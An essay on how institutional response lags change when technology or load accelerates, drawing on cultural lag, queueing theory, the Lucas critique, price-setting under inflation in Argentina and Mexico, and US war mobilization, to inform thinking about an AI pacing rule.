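# Do institutions adapt faster when technology changes faster? What past lags can tell an AI pacing rule

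## Why a lag measured in slow times may not hold in fast ones

Legislatures, courts, regulators and public offices usually respond to a new technology after it has begun to change people's lives, often years or decades later. Some people want to use these past delays to decide how fast artificial intelligence should advance. But many of the earlier technologies changed slowly by today's standards, and the same institutions may not take as long to respond to a faster one.

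A regulator might need ten years to write working safety rules for a product with a new generation every five years, so that two generations have passed by the time the rules take effect. If the same regulator then faced a product that changed ten times faster, with a new generation every six months, we couldn't tell from the first case how far behind its rules would fall. It might again need ten years, in which case twenty generations would pass and the rules would describe something nobody sells any more. Or it might finish in one year, in which case only two generations would pass and the public would be no worse protected than the first time.

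The pace is how much the technology, or the load it puts on an institution, changes per unit of time. The lag is the time from a change that calls for a response to a working institutional response. The change per lag is the pace multiplied by the lag, or how far the technology moves before the institution has responded. In the example, the change per lag was two generations at first, and afterwards it could be two or twenty, depending on what happens to the lag.

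### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the delay its best-known name, cultural lag. He distinguished a society's material culture (its machines, buildings and raw materials) from its adaptive culture (the customs, laws and institutions people use to adjust to it). He argued that material culture usually changes first, and that for a while the old rules fit the new conditions badly.

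Ogburn's main test was compensation for injured workers in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk when he took the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's negligence. This did little harm while tools were simple and accidents few. Machine industry made accidents common, and Ogburn judged that the country needed automatic compensation by sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most of the industrial states had it by about 1915, so he put the lag at roughly half a century. He calculated that 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, assuming the accident rates of the 1910s also held earlier.

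Legal writers call much the same thing the "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the "structural inability" of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, citing the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses and a 2011 volume by Gary Marchant and others. In that volume, Rejeski (2011) counted around 50 products on the market in 2005 that their makers described as using nanotechnology, and 1,300 by the end of 2010. He thought the gap between private innovation and public response seemed to be growing. *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) repeats the writer Larry Downes's general version of the idea, that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change incrementally.

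A growing gap between technology and institutions is weak evidence that slowness is a fixed property of institutions, as phrases like "structural inability" suggest. The gap widens if the pace of technology rises and the lag stays the same, but it also widens if the lag shrinks by less than the pace rises, so an institution can speed up and still fall further behind. According to an essay in The Bridge (2018), the pacing problem will force governments to rethink how they regulate, which would make the lag respond to the pace.

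Ogburn left open whether lags shorten when technology changes faster. He wrote that lags would pile up if material change kept accelerating, which requires them to stay roughly the same length as the pace rises. But he added that they might pile up so far that people would change them "in a somewhat wholesale fashion", for which "revolution" was probably the word. That would require enough strain to cut the lags short.

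### Three kinds of lag

What happens to a lag under a faster pace depends on what is holding up the response.

A *fixed lag* is set by a calendar, a procedure or biology. It should stay the same length when technology speeds up, so the amount of change during each lag should rise in proportion to the pace. Ogburn's example was the American state legislatures of his day, most of which met only every two years. Rejeski's nanotechnology products arrived at an average of about 250 a year, so about 500 would have appeared in a two-year interval, and 5,000 at ten times the pace. Some fixed lags can be shortened, as when a governor calls a special session, but others, such as the length of a pregnancy, cannot.

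A *triggered lag* ends when the mismatch has grown large enough to force someone to act. If a gardener mows whenever the grass reaches ten centimetres, and the grass grows twice as fast in a wet spring, the gardener will mow twice as often. The lag halves, and the grass is no taller than usual at each mowing. With this kind of lag, faster change brings a faster response, and the amount of change during each lag stays the same.

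Regulators sometimes wait on purpose, which looks like a triggered lag but is harder to predict. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, they often wait for more clarity because the technology may fail and an early rule may regulate too much or too little. Faster technological change could shorten this wait by providing evidence sooner, or lengthen it if the product keeps changing before anyone understands it.

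After decades in which very little happened, workers' compensation laws spread quickly, as if something had triggered them. Five states had laws in force at the beginning of 1912, and forty had them by 1920. Workplace deaths alone had clearly not been enough to trigger the change, and the obstacle was not the lack of a design, since Germany had a working plan in 1884. Part of Ogburn's explanation was that one class felt the need for the change while society as a whole had to make it. Whether a mismatch triggers change depends on how much of it reaches the people with the power to act, which can be a small part of the total.

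A *capacity-limited lag* comes from a queue. A post office clerk works at the same speed all day, but customers wait much longer at noon than at ten because more of them arrive at noon. Similarly, when technology changes faster, an institution with this kind of lag has more cases to handle and takes longer to respond, so the change per lag rises by more than the pace does.

A single number can describe all of this. The elasticity of the lag is the percentage by which the lag shortens when the pace rises by one per cent. It is zero for the rubbish lorry, one for the lawn and negative for the post office. With two observations, an estimate of the average elasticity between them is

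elasticity = −ln(new lag ÷ old lag) ÷ ln(new pace ÷ old pace).

An institution whose lag falls from ten years to five while the pace of technology quadruples has an elasticity of 0.5. If the pace rises tenfold, the regulator's lag spans twenty product generations if the elasticity is zero, about six if it is 0.5, and two, as before, if it is one. The lag spans fewer generations than before only if the elasticity is above one.

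The elasticity may not be constant either, because most real responses mix different kinds of delay. Suppose the regulator spent nine of its ten years waiting for enough trouble to justify action, and the tenth on drafting and hearings, which take a year at any pace. At ten times the pace, the waiting shrinks to 0.9 years and the total to 1.9, an average elasticity of about 0.7. At a hundred times the pace, the total is still 1.09 years, because drafting and hearings still take a year. The average elasticity over that second tenfold rise is only about 0.2, and almost 22 generations of the technology now pass during the lag, up from the original two. Someone who studied only the first acceleration would badly overestimate how well the regulator would cope with the second.

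### What a queue does near capacity

Queues deserve a closer look because their behaviour surprises most people. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a single server, cases that arrive at random, and handling times that vary at random around an average. As long as arrivals stay below capacity, the average time that a case spends in the system, waiting and handling together, is

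mean time in system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

Take an office that can process 100 cases a month.

| Arrivals per month | Mean time in system | Average number of cases on hand | Elasticity of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 months (about 14 hours) | 1 | −1 |
| 90 | 0.1 months (3 days) | 9 | −9 |
| 99 | 1 month | 99 | −99 |

Arrivals not quite double from the top row to the bottom, but the lag becomes fifty times longer. The staff work as fast as before but have less spare capacity. Random arrivals sometimes bunch up, and after a busy week an office with room for 50 extra cases a month catches up almost at once, while an office with room for one extra case takes a very long time.

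In the quiet years, a researcher would have found a mean time of 0.018 months at 45 arrivals a month and 0.022 months at 55, a difference of a few hours. The researcher could easily have concluded that the office's lag was fixed. Researchers often cannot tell a fixed lag from a capacity-limited one using data from slow times, because the two differ noticeably only when the load gets close to capacity.

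Above 100 arrivals a month the formula no longer applies, because there is no stable average. At 110 a month the backlog grows by ten cases every month, reaching about 120 after a year, and a new arrival then waits more than a month. At 150 a month it reaches 600 within the year, which is six months of work. The lag now depends on how long the surge has lasted as well as on its size. The backlog also remains after the surge ends. If arrivals drop back to 90 a month, the office can clear only ten backlogged cases a month, so clearing 600 takes five years.

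Real offices respond to overload, a load above their processing capacity, by hiring people or working overtime. They may also skip checks, which keeps the lag down but causes harm elsewhere. Overload can therefore show up as a growing backlog, more errors or abandoned checks, and someone who tracks only the waiting time will miss the last two.

### The Lucas critique

In the queueing model, the old number fails even though everyone behaves as before. It can also fail because people change their behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the models used to advise governments. Economists fitted equations to past data, then used them to simulate policies that nobody had tried. But the equations summarise firms' and households' decisions, which depend on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the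 decisions, so equations fitted under the old policy can fail under the new one.

One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy new machines. Firms that expect the credit to end next year buy sooner, while those that believe it is permanent have no reason to rush. Existing estimates treated every tax change as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that is usually absent for five years and then available for one would raise investment in that year by about 4.5 times as much as those estimates implied. In the most extreme case, the ratio was about seven. He acknowledged that modeling firms' slow adjustment more realistically would probably lower these figures somewhat.

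Lucas granted that the models forecast well over short periods, because forecasters kept refitting them to recent data. But he argued that this success was no evidence of what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, a lag that has held through thirty years of steady change is very little evidence of how long the lag would be during a sudden acceleration.

The argument also applies to institutions. The regulator took ten years partly because of how many staff it hired, how long it consulted and how much evidence it demanded. Officials made those choices for a slow technology and might choose differently for a fast one.

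Lucas, however, assumed that people make the best decision they can with what they know. A legislature's members have opposed interests, and half a century of uncompensated accidents doesn't look like anybody's best decision. The critique is a reason to distrust the old figure, but it doesn't show whether the lag will lengthen or shorten, or by how much. It also doesn't apply to the parts of a lag that nobody decides, such as those set by biology.

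Lucas thought economists had some chance of forecasting how people would respond to a new rule if the government announced it and the public understood it in advance, but no chance of forecasting how they would respond to a string of unexplained decisions. If institutions are similar, one that sees a surge coming may behave quite differently from one that doesn't.

### What a case must report

We can test this by looking at episodes in which the pace of change or the load on institutions rose sharply. Some may be cases of compressed adaptation, in which an institution responds in much less time than institutions of its kind normally take. But an episode counts as evidence only if its record includes the normal lag, the lag under pressure, the quality of the result, and what people had prepared beforehand.

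The normal lag is hard to measure because both its start and its end can be unclear. Ogburn could date the end of his lag to within a few years, but he could place the beginning only within a twenty-year span, because accidents increased gradually. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which deals with robots that run on AI models, proposes that only a substantive response should mark the end of a lag: a change in an enforceable obligation, the opening of a formal regulatory or competition review, a funded adjustment programme, or material support that reaches people. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This test is sensible but generous, since a formal review can open years before any working rule exists. Researchers have to use the same endpoint for slow and fast periods, because comparing a finished statute from the slow period with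 an announcement from the fast one would make institutions appear to have sped up even if they had not.

For the lag under pressure, the record also has to show how much the pace rose, because the elasticity can't be computed without that figure. It has to include failures too, because an institution that never responded has no end date and tends to drop out of the data, which makes institutions look quicker than they were. Six American states still had no compensation law in force in January 1922, and an accurate average has to count each of them as a lag lasting at least until then. Coverage matters for a similar reason. As Liu notes, a sector can respond promptly to the deployments it sees but see only a small share of all deployments.

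Institutions that adapt quickly can also adapt badly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that a rush to govern new things may sacrifice the law's durability and generality, which let one rule serve many people for a long time. Early compensation laws show why a researcher measuring a lag should check whether a law lasted. Maryland enacted a limited one in 1902, Montana followed in 1909 and New York in 1910, and courts struck down all three. Ending Ogburn's lag at the Maryland law would have shortened it by some thirteen years.

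Error rates, reversals and repeals are reasonable signs of quality, but they won't settle every case. Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, object to describing adaptation as "catching up", because adapting to a technology involves deciding what a good life and a good society are. Two people can agree on how long a response took and still disagree about whether it was an adaptation.

Preparation matters because work on a response may have begun long before the emergency. If a response takes one year and rests on nine years of earlier work, the one-year figure applies only to institutions that have done similar work. American states passed their compensation laws in a rush after 1910, but by then they could look at more than twenty-five years of foreign practice, so their speed partly reflects how fast a legislature can copy. Good drafting doesn't seem to be enough to prepare for changing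 technology. Bennett Moses examined the techniques lawyers use to keep statutes neutral between technologies and concluded that they may treat existing technologies properly but fail when the technology keeps changing. She looked to the wider institutional setting instead. An account of what an institution had ready should therefore cover the people it employed, the powers they held and the procedures they had already practised, as well as the laws in force.

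## Price setting under inflation: a lag measured at many speeds

Most institutions have been through too few changes of pace for anyone to plot their lag against pace, but shops have been through many. When prices in general are rising, a price that a shop leaves unchanged gradually becomes too low, and this happens faster when inflation is higher. Economists have recorded how long firms leave their prices unchanged at inflation rates from slightly below zero to thousands of per cent a year. Here the pace is the inflation rate, the lag is how long a price stays the same, and the change per lag is how far the price falls behind before the firm corrects it.

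### Two models of when a price changes

In the economist Guillermo Calvo's 1983 model, every firm has the same probability of being able to change its price each month, however wrong its current price has become. If that probability is one in six, the average price lasts six months, whether inflation is 2 per cent a year or 200 per cent. Over those six months, other prices rise by about 1 per cent at the lower rate and 73 per cent at the higher. In other versions, firms revise prices at regular intervals. In both kinds of model the average lag is fixed, so its elasticity with respect to inflation is zero. Central banks commonly use such models, according to *Large shocks travel fast* (Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara, 2024).

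In a menu-cost model, a firm can change its price at any time but pays a fixed cost for each change, such as the cost of printing new menus, so it waits until the price is wrong enough to be worth correcting. This is a triggered lag, but the trigger can move, unlike that of the gardener in the previous section, who always mowed at ten centimetres. When inflation is higher, the firm lets its price drift a little further before correcting it, just as a gardener who disliked mowing would let the grass grow a little taller in a wet spring to avoid mowing too often.

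We can work out how much taller. Suppose prices in general rise at a steady rate π, and the firm changes its own price every T months. It does best to start slightly too high and finish equally far below the right price, so its price slips by πT over the period, and the average squared error is (πT)²/12. If the firm loses B times the squared error in profit each month, and each price change costs c, its average monthly cost is

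B(πT)²/12 + c/T.

The first term grows with the wait and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when

T³ = 6c/(Bπ²),

so the best waiting time is proportional to π to the power of −2/3. The elasticity of the lag is two thirds. If inflation is eight times as high, the firm waits a quarter as long, because 8 to the power of 2/3 is 4. But eight times the pace for a quarter of the time is twice the change, so each price is twice as far behind when the firm corrects it. At 64 times the original inflation, the firm waits a sixteenth as long and its price is four times as far behind. The firm is doing the best it can throughout, and it still falls further behind as the pace rises.

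### Argentina, 1988–1997

*From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices* (Alvarez, Beraja and colleagues, 2019) tested this prediction on the individual prices used to calculate the consumer price index for Buenos Aires. Argentine prices rose by almost 5,000 per cent in 1989 and by 1,500 per cent in 1990. After a stabilization plan in 1991, inflation fell quickly, and from 1993 prices were roughly stable and sometimes fell.

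The researchers had 8.6 million price records from December 1988 to September 1997, for 506 goods and services that made up about 84 per cent of household spending. Government price collectors visited the same shops every two weeks for standard goods, such as chicken and lettuce, and every month for most others, such as shoes. The researchers estimated how long prices lasted from the share of shops that changed a price between visits. They compared this with average inflation over the expected life of the price, because a firm setting a price cares about future inflation.

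| Annual inflation | Standard goods: median months between changes | Other goods and services: median months between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| 10–100% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 100–500% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Above 500% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Near zero, inflation hardly affected how often prices changed; an increase from zero to 1 per cent a year made price changes only 0.04 per cent more frequent. The frequency began to climb somewhere below 5 per cent inflation, and above about 14 per cent it rose with a roughly constant elasticity. Alvarez and colleagues put that elasticity between one half and two thirds, depending mainly on how they combined the different goods. The lag is one divided by the frequency, so it falls with the same elasticity. At an elasticity of one half, an eightfold rise in inflation would cut the lag to about 35 per cent of its previous length and nearly triple the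 change in the price level per lag.

The estimates are weakest at the highest inflation rates. A price collector who visits every two weeks can't tell whether a price changed twice between visits, so the estimate that a typical price lasted about a week in mid-1989 depends on an assumption about what happened in between. Excluding periods with inflation above 200 per cent gave elasticities of 0.63 and 0.48 under two different methods, so the result doesn't depend on the most extreme months. The formula also assumes steady inflation, which Argentina didn't have, but simulations of a country expecting inflation to fall gave similar results.

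The curve does not seem peculiar to Argentina. The researchers compared their figures with studies of the United States, the euro area, Norway, Mexico, Poland, Israel and Brazil. At a given rate of inflation, firms elsewhere mostly changed prices about as often as Argentine firms had, although Brazilian firms did so more often.

High inflation also removed most of the differences in how long different goods' prices lasted. When inflation was below 10 per cent, prices lasted about 14 months longer for types of standard goods at the 90th percentile of duration than for those at the 10th. Above 500 per cent, the difference was 0.6 months. At low inflation, most price changes reflect a firm's own circumstances, such as a bad harvest or a cheaper supplier, which vary between goods. Very high inflation outweighs these circumstances and gives every firm the same reason to change its prices. If institutions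 behave the same way, ranking them by their lags when technology changes slowly may do little to predict which will respond first when it changes quickly.

Faster repricing didn't stop the harm from growing. Shops changed their prices at different moments, so at high inflation the same good could have quite different prices in different shops, and buyers struggled to tell what things really cost. The researchers estimated that this extra spread in prices cost about 1.5 per cent of national output a year at 100 per cent inflation, and about 8.5 per cent at 500 per cent.

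### Why the curve starts flat

Gagnon (2009), in *Price Setting during Low and High Inflation*, found the same pattern in Mexico. The peso lost more than 40 per cent of its value against the dollar in about a week in December 1994, and consumer price inflation rose from 6.8 per cent in 1994 to 41.8 per cent in 1995, then fell to 3.9 per cent by 2001. Among goods whose prices the government didn't regulate, the share changing price each month had no detectable relationship with inflation when inflation was below 12.5 per cent. Above that level, the share rose by 0.43 percentage points for each extra percentage point of annual inflation.

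The share of these goods that changed price rose from 24.2 per cent in an average month of 1994 to 64.3 per cent in April 1995. Those shares imply that the typical life of a price fell from about 3.6 months to one month, while the annual inflation rate for these goods rose from 7.2 to 82.9 per cent. By the formula in the previous section, the average elasticity was about 0.54. April was unusual because the government raised value added tax from 10 to 15 per cent on the first, and shops passed on the increase within the month. Their response is still evidence of how quickly firms can act when they all have a reason to.

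Gagnon also worked out why the early part of the curve is flat. As inflation rose from a low level, firms raised prices more often and cut them less often, and the two changes almost exactly cancelled out. Firms were responding to inflation even though the total number of price changes barely moved. Once inflation passed 10 to 15 per cent, too few price cuts remained to offset the additional increases, so the total began to rise.

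The lag depends on inflation, even though it looks fixed in the flat part. From 1993 onwards, prices in Buenos Aires lasted about half a year, and small movements in inflation made no difference to that. An economist who had only those records would reasonably have chosen Calvo's model and predicted that prices would also last half a year in a hyperinflation. In the hyperinflation of 1989, firms waited about a week. At that rate of inflation, general prices rose about sevenfold in half a year, so a firm that waited that long would have ended up charging a seventh of the right price. More data from the quiet years would only have made the economist more confident in the wrong prediction.

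Mexican services, such as schooling and repairs, came closer to following a schedule, with prices changing mostly in January and September each year. But the busiest month on record was April 1995, when 43.9 per cent of them changed, compared with 20 to 28 per cent in a normal September. The tax increase explains some of this, but firms could clearly change prices outside their usual months. A lag that follows the calendar in quiet times may therefore be a habit rather than a constraint. Services still responded less than goods. The average monthly share of services changing price rose from 10.4 per cent in late 1994 to 24.7 per cent in early 1995, while for goods it rose from 24.3 to 50.2 per cent.

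### The cost shock of 2022

Energy costs jumped in 2022 after years of low inflation. Cavallo and colleagues studied daily online prices at 58 food retailers in six European countries and the United States. Before 2022, the average food or drink price changed 1.9 times a year. In 2022 and 2023, these prices changed more than twice as often, and French manufacturers and service firms also changed their prices more often.

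An average from quiet times would have missed this, but the researchers found other evidence of a triggered lag in the sizes of price changes before the shock. If firms revised prices at random moments, many changes would be tiny, because some firms would get their chance soon after the last one. Tiny changes were rare, which suggests that firms mostly waited until a price was well out of line. Cavallo and colleagues built a model that could behave like Calvo's, like a strict menu-cost model, or like anything in between, and fitted it to the pre-2022 data. In the fitted model, a firm becomes more likely to change its price as that price gets further from the right one.

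They then simulated a sudden 20 per cent rise in costs, and the frequency of price changes rose by about as much as it had in reality. A 15 per cent rise in costs doubled the frequency, and a 10 per cent rise increased it by half. For small shocks, the model behaved much like Calvo's. Anyone measuring an institution's lag in quiet times could use the same method, recording both how long the institution took to act and how bad the mismatch was each time it did.

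This is weaker evidence than a real forecast, since the researchers already knew what had happened when they chose their model. Prices also adjusted faster in the model than in reality. The researchers suggest that making each firm's best price depend on its rivals' prices could slow the model's adjustment, because no firm would want to change its price first.

Later work with a broader set of prices found a smaller effect. Gautier, Conflitti and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Price Stickiness in the Euro Area During an Inflation Surge*, used the records behind the consumer price indices of nine countries. About 12 per cent of prices changed each month in 2022, compared with an average of 8 per cent over 2010–2019, which implies that the typical life of a price fell from about twelve months to eight. Products that relied more on imported energy responded more strongly. By the end of 2024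 the frequency was close to its pre-pandemic level, so firms had sped up only while they had a reason to. Gautier and colleagues also estimated that inflation would have peaked almost one percentage point lower if firms hadn't sped up. Changing prices more often helped each firm catch up with its costs but made prices rise faster for everybody else. For the United States, *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026) cites research showing that firms also changed prices more often as the economy reopened after the pandemic.

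### From shops to institutions

Changing a price is one of the easiest kinds of adaptation. A shop manager can do it without anyone's agreement and can change it back the next week if it was a mistake. Most institutional reforms take much more effort and are harder to undo.

An expensive reform could come late and still speed up as the pace of change rises. In the formula for the waiting time, a cost a thousand times larger makes the firm wait ten times as long at every rate of inflation, but the elasticity is still two thirds. The formula is only reliable when the cost is fairly small, so this result may not hold for large costs.

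A bigger problem is that the formula assumes one person compares the loss from waiting with the cost of acting. A shop that loses money on a wrong price can change it, but Ogburn's injured workers had no such control over compensation laws. When a reform needs the agreement of many people, faster technological change may increase the pressure to act but also give them more to disagree about. Even shops, which can change their prices without a vote, seem to slow down when each is watching what the others do.

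A new price also takes effect as soon as the manager decides on it, so almost all of the lag is waiting, which can shrink. An institution, like the regulator in the previous section, has to draft and consult as well, and that part of its lag may not shrink.

For these reasons, two thirds is better treated as a favourable case than a typical one, though it isn't a strict upper limit. A law could require a review every time a measure of the technology doubled, whether or not officials thought it worth the trouble. The wait for each review would then shrink in full proportion to the increase in pace, but this would work only if officials could finish one review before the next was due.

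## American war mobilization, 1940–1945

To supply the war, American factories had to start making things they had never made, or had made only by hand, and the government had to learn how to decide which factories got the steel. The demands on both rose suddenly. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) reports that government purchases grew from 9 per cent of national output at the start of the war to 44 per cent in 1945. The factories sped up well before the government had a working system for directing them, although economists still disagree about how much the factories learned.

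### Aircraft and ships

In May 1940, with France collapsing, President Franklin Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes. American firms then built planes to order and largely by hand. Two economists, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, estimated that the country didn't have the capacity to reach the goal. The approximate output of military aircraft was:

| Year | Aircraft built |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 |
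| 1941 | 19,000 |
| 1942 | 48,000 |
| 1943 | 86,000 |
| 1944 | 96,000 |

The growth came late. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, notes that factories had finished only one in twelve of the war's roughly 300,000 aircraft by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a year and a half after Roosevelt set his goal. Part of this delay looks close to fixed. Ilzetzki found that spending on aircraft factory buildings took about nine months to become working floor space, even in wartime and with the government paying for much of it.

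Shipyards sped up even more. The Liberty ship was a plain cargo ship that many yards built to one standard design. The first, the Patrick Henry, took 244 days from the laying of the keel to delivery at the end of 1941. Yards later averaged about six weeks. In November 1942, a yard in Richmond, California, launched the Robert E. Peary less than five days after laying its keel, but this was a publicity stunt. Workers had done much of the work beforehand by assembling large sections of the ship, and no yard could keep up that rate.

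### Did pressure make the factories learn?

Economists have long used wartime factories as evidence for learning by doing, the idea that a factory needs fewer hours to build each plane as it gains experience. But the government gave more orders to factories it expected to deliver. Ilzetzki showed that the production lines with the largest total output by May 1945 were already more productive 16 months earlier. High productivity may therefore have brought in the orders, and a simple learning curve can't separate this effect from learning by doing.

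Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using changes in military strategy. The armed forces decided whether they needed more bombers or more fighters according to how the war was going. In 1943, for example, they wanted many more fighters because bombers needed escorts, not because of how well any one fighter plant was run. So he predicted the demand on each production line from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. He had monthly reports from 61 plants building 83 models, including the hours of direct labour that went into the last plane delivered each month.

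When demand on a production line rose by 1 per cent relative to other lines, its output per hour rose by about a third of a per cent within a year. In plants that had been running closest to their limits early in the war, gains in labour productivity were about 60 per cent larger than in less strained plants, and gains in total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, were twice as large. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", and the version of the paper published in 2024 has the same main conclusion.

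The strained plants had more to gain from changing how they worked, since adding another shift was already expensive. They were more likely to replace custom building with production lines and standard parts, though the evidence, from news and company reports, is only suggestive. They also sent about 10 per cent of their production hours to outside suppliers in the six months after a rise in demand, while less strained plants sent out no more than before. Managers tried to improve morale and working conditions to keep people from missing shifts or quitting.

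In the queueing model of the first section, capacity stays the same however many cases arrive. These plants increased their capacity because of the load, so the model omits one way an overloaded institution can cope. But higher productivity met only part of the extra demand. If productivity rose by a third of a per cent for each per cent of extra demand, even when the increase was large, a plant facing twice the demand would become about 26 per cent more productive and would still need about 59 per cent more hours of labour. The plants could hire those workers because the government was paying. Most contracts reimbursed a firm's costs and added a fixed fee for each aircraft, so a plant didn't have to fund its reorganization out of a fixed budget, as a public office often must.

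The study compares plants with one another in the same month, so it can't show whether the industry as a whole became more productive. Strain also wasn't assigned to plants at random. The strained plants were older, for instance, though adjusting for age made the result slightly stronger. Even the less strained plants were busy by peacetime standards, so the study compares high pressure with very high pressure and offers little evidence about an institution that starts with plenty of slack.

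### The case for less learning

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, re-examined the shipyards using archival records of their investment and the quality of their ships. His estimates of learning depended heavily on whether he accounted for new investment, since a yard with better cranes and more welding equipment will build faster even if nobody in it has learned anything. Ilzetzki reads Thompson's results as showing that extra capital explains a large part of the yards' productivity growth. The source of the gain matters for predicting how another institution will respond to pressure, because one that gets the extra work without the extra equipment shouldn't expect the same gain.

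Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of their productivity growth by letting quality fall, a decline that building times do not measure. Some Liberty ships developed serious cracks in their hulls, and a few broke in two. Welding was faster than riveting, but it joined the plates into one continuous piece of steel through which a crack could run. The steel of the time could also turn brittle in cold water.

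These criticisms apply less to the aircraft study. Ilzetzki measured each plant's floor space and found almost the same results after adjusting for investment in equipment. He also treated every significant design change as a new model, so he didn't count a switch to a simpler plane as a gain in productivity. But neither step would detect whether workers built the same model less carefully when rushed.

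Alexander Field makes a broader objection in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), where he argues that manufacturing became less productive during the war. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he estimates that total factor productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, a total loss of nearly a fifth. It fell by 1.4 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948, after growing by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941.

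His main explanation is that factories suddenly had to make different products. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, gives a peacetime example. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, it had to retool its whole production line, and output fell from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000. During the war, much of American industry went through a similar change at once, while also running short of rubber, petroleum and workers. Manufacturers hoarded materials, and production kept stopping and starting.

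Factories can learn quickly on every product and still not improve overall. Suppose a plant needs 100 hours to produce a given amount of bomber output, and practice cuts this to 50. It then switches to a new model, needs 100 hours again for equally useful output, and gets back down to 50. Hours would fall in almost every month, but the plant would be no better at producing bombers at the end of the second run than at the end of the first.

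Field's wartime figures depend on how much better the new products were, which nobody can judge very well. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24 it partly replaced. If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, prices hadn't really gone up, but if it was worth two, prices had gone up by half and the same spending bought a third less. The usual way to settle this is to see what customers will pay, but the only customer was a government at war. Officials at the time assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field puts more trust in the comparison of 1941 with 1948, two peacetime years, and acknowledges that the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

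Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because Ilzetzki compared production lines making particular models, while Field measured all of manufacturing as its products changed. They disagree somewhat about what lasted. Field argues that most of the learning was specific to weapons that the country soon stopped making, but Ilzetzki found that strained plants that produced a lot during the war filed more patents in the following decade.

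When measuring lags, it matters whether an institution gets more work or different work. An institution that gets more of the same cases may improve with practice, as the bomber plants did. But faster-changing technology also changes the kind of cases, so the institution may have to start learning again each time. If the changes come quickly enough, it could spend most of its time on the slow early part of the learning curve.

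### Three years to a working control system

While factories converted to war production, the government kept replacing the agencies that were supposed to direct them. Its central problem was dividing scarce materials so that the most urgent weapons got built and no factory stood idle waiting for copper.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1939 | Roosevelt creates the War Resources Board to plan for mobilization, then dissolves it in November |
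| May 1940 | National Defense Advisory Commission |
| January 1941 | Office of Production Management starts work |
| August 1941 | Supply Priorities and Allocations Board |
| January 1942 | War Production Board, under Donald Nelson |
| September 1942 | Open dispute over whether the military programme is feasible |
| November 1942 | War Production Board announces the Controlled Materials Plan |
| April 1943 | The plan goes into partial operation |
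| May 1943 | Office of War Mobilization, under James Byrnes |
| July 1943 | The Controlled Materials Plan goes into full operation |

The full system was in place about 38 months after the advisory commission, and almost 19 months after Pearl Harbor.

The first method was to give each contract a priority rating. A factory with an A-1 order had to finish it before starting on an A-2 order. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe how this broke down. Officials didn't want to be responsible for delays, so they tended to give A-1 to everything that crossed their desks, and contractors did the same for their suppliers. An A-1 rating soon gave contractors little assurance of getting steel. In November 1941, the authorities split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added new ratings above those. More grades couldn't solve the problem, because ratings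 set the order in which contracts were filled but didn't limit the total amount ordered.

By the spring of 1942, the ratings clearly needed replacing. Under the first replacement, the Production Requirements Plan, manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks to the War Production Board, which would then decide how much of each material each manufacturer could buy. The board was meant to clear up the overload, but it became overloaded itself because it had too few staff and too little time to organize the long list of materials. Time magazine reported that the plan had been overwhelmed by its own paperwork.

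Meanwhile, the shortages got worse. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history, the economy's slack disappeared between the spring and autumn of 1942. In the summer and autumn, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines shut down briefly because materials had stopped arriving.

### The feasibility dispute

Part of the trouble was that the armed forces had ordered more than the country could make. Kuznets, who had joined the War Production Board's planning staff, may have been the first to identify the problem, in a memo of March 1942. He had helped to develop national income accounting, and he and Nathan compared the whole military programme with what the economy and its labour force could produce (Edelstein 2001, *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*). Nobody could have found the problem by checking contracts one at a time,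 because each might have been feasible on its own.

Their full report reached the military in September, six months after the memo. According to HistoryNet, the danger was that factories would turn out tanks without treads and aircraft without spark plugs. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply, was furious. After about two weeks of open argument, the military accepted that its goals shouldn't be far above estimated maximum production, and Nelson agreed to a new system for materials involving both soldiers and civilians.

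Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* called Nathan an "all-out expansionist" when he joined the board. Yet he and Kuznets had badly underestimated aircraft production in 1940, and two years later they persuaded the military that its programme was too large. One plausible reason for the difference is that in 1940 the aircraft industry could still draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, while by late 1942 the programmes were competing with one another for them. An institution's measured capacity may be a poor guide to what it can do when it can draw resources from elsewhere, but a much better guide when it has to compete for them.

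### The Controlled Materials Plan

The new plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Each claimant agency, such as the War Department or the Navy, submitted an estimate of its needs. The War Production Board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agency had to fit its programme to its allotment and divide the metal among its main contractors, who passed numbered shares down to their suppliers along with their orders. Mills shipped metal to fill orders that carried these numbers. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

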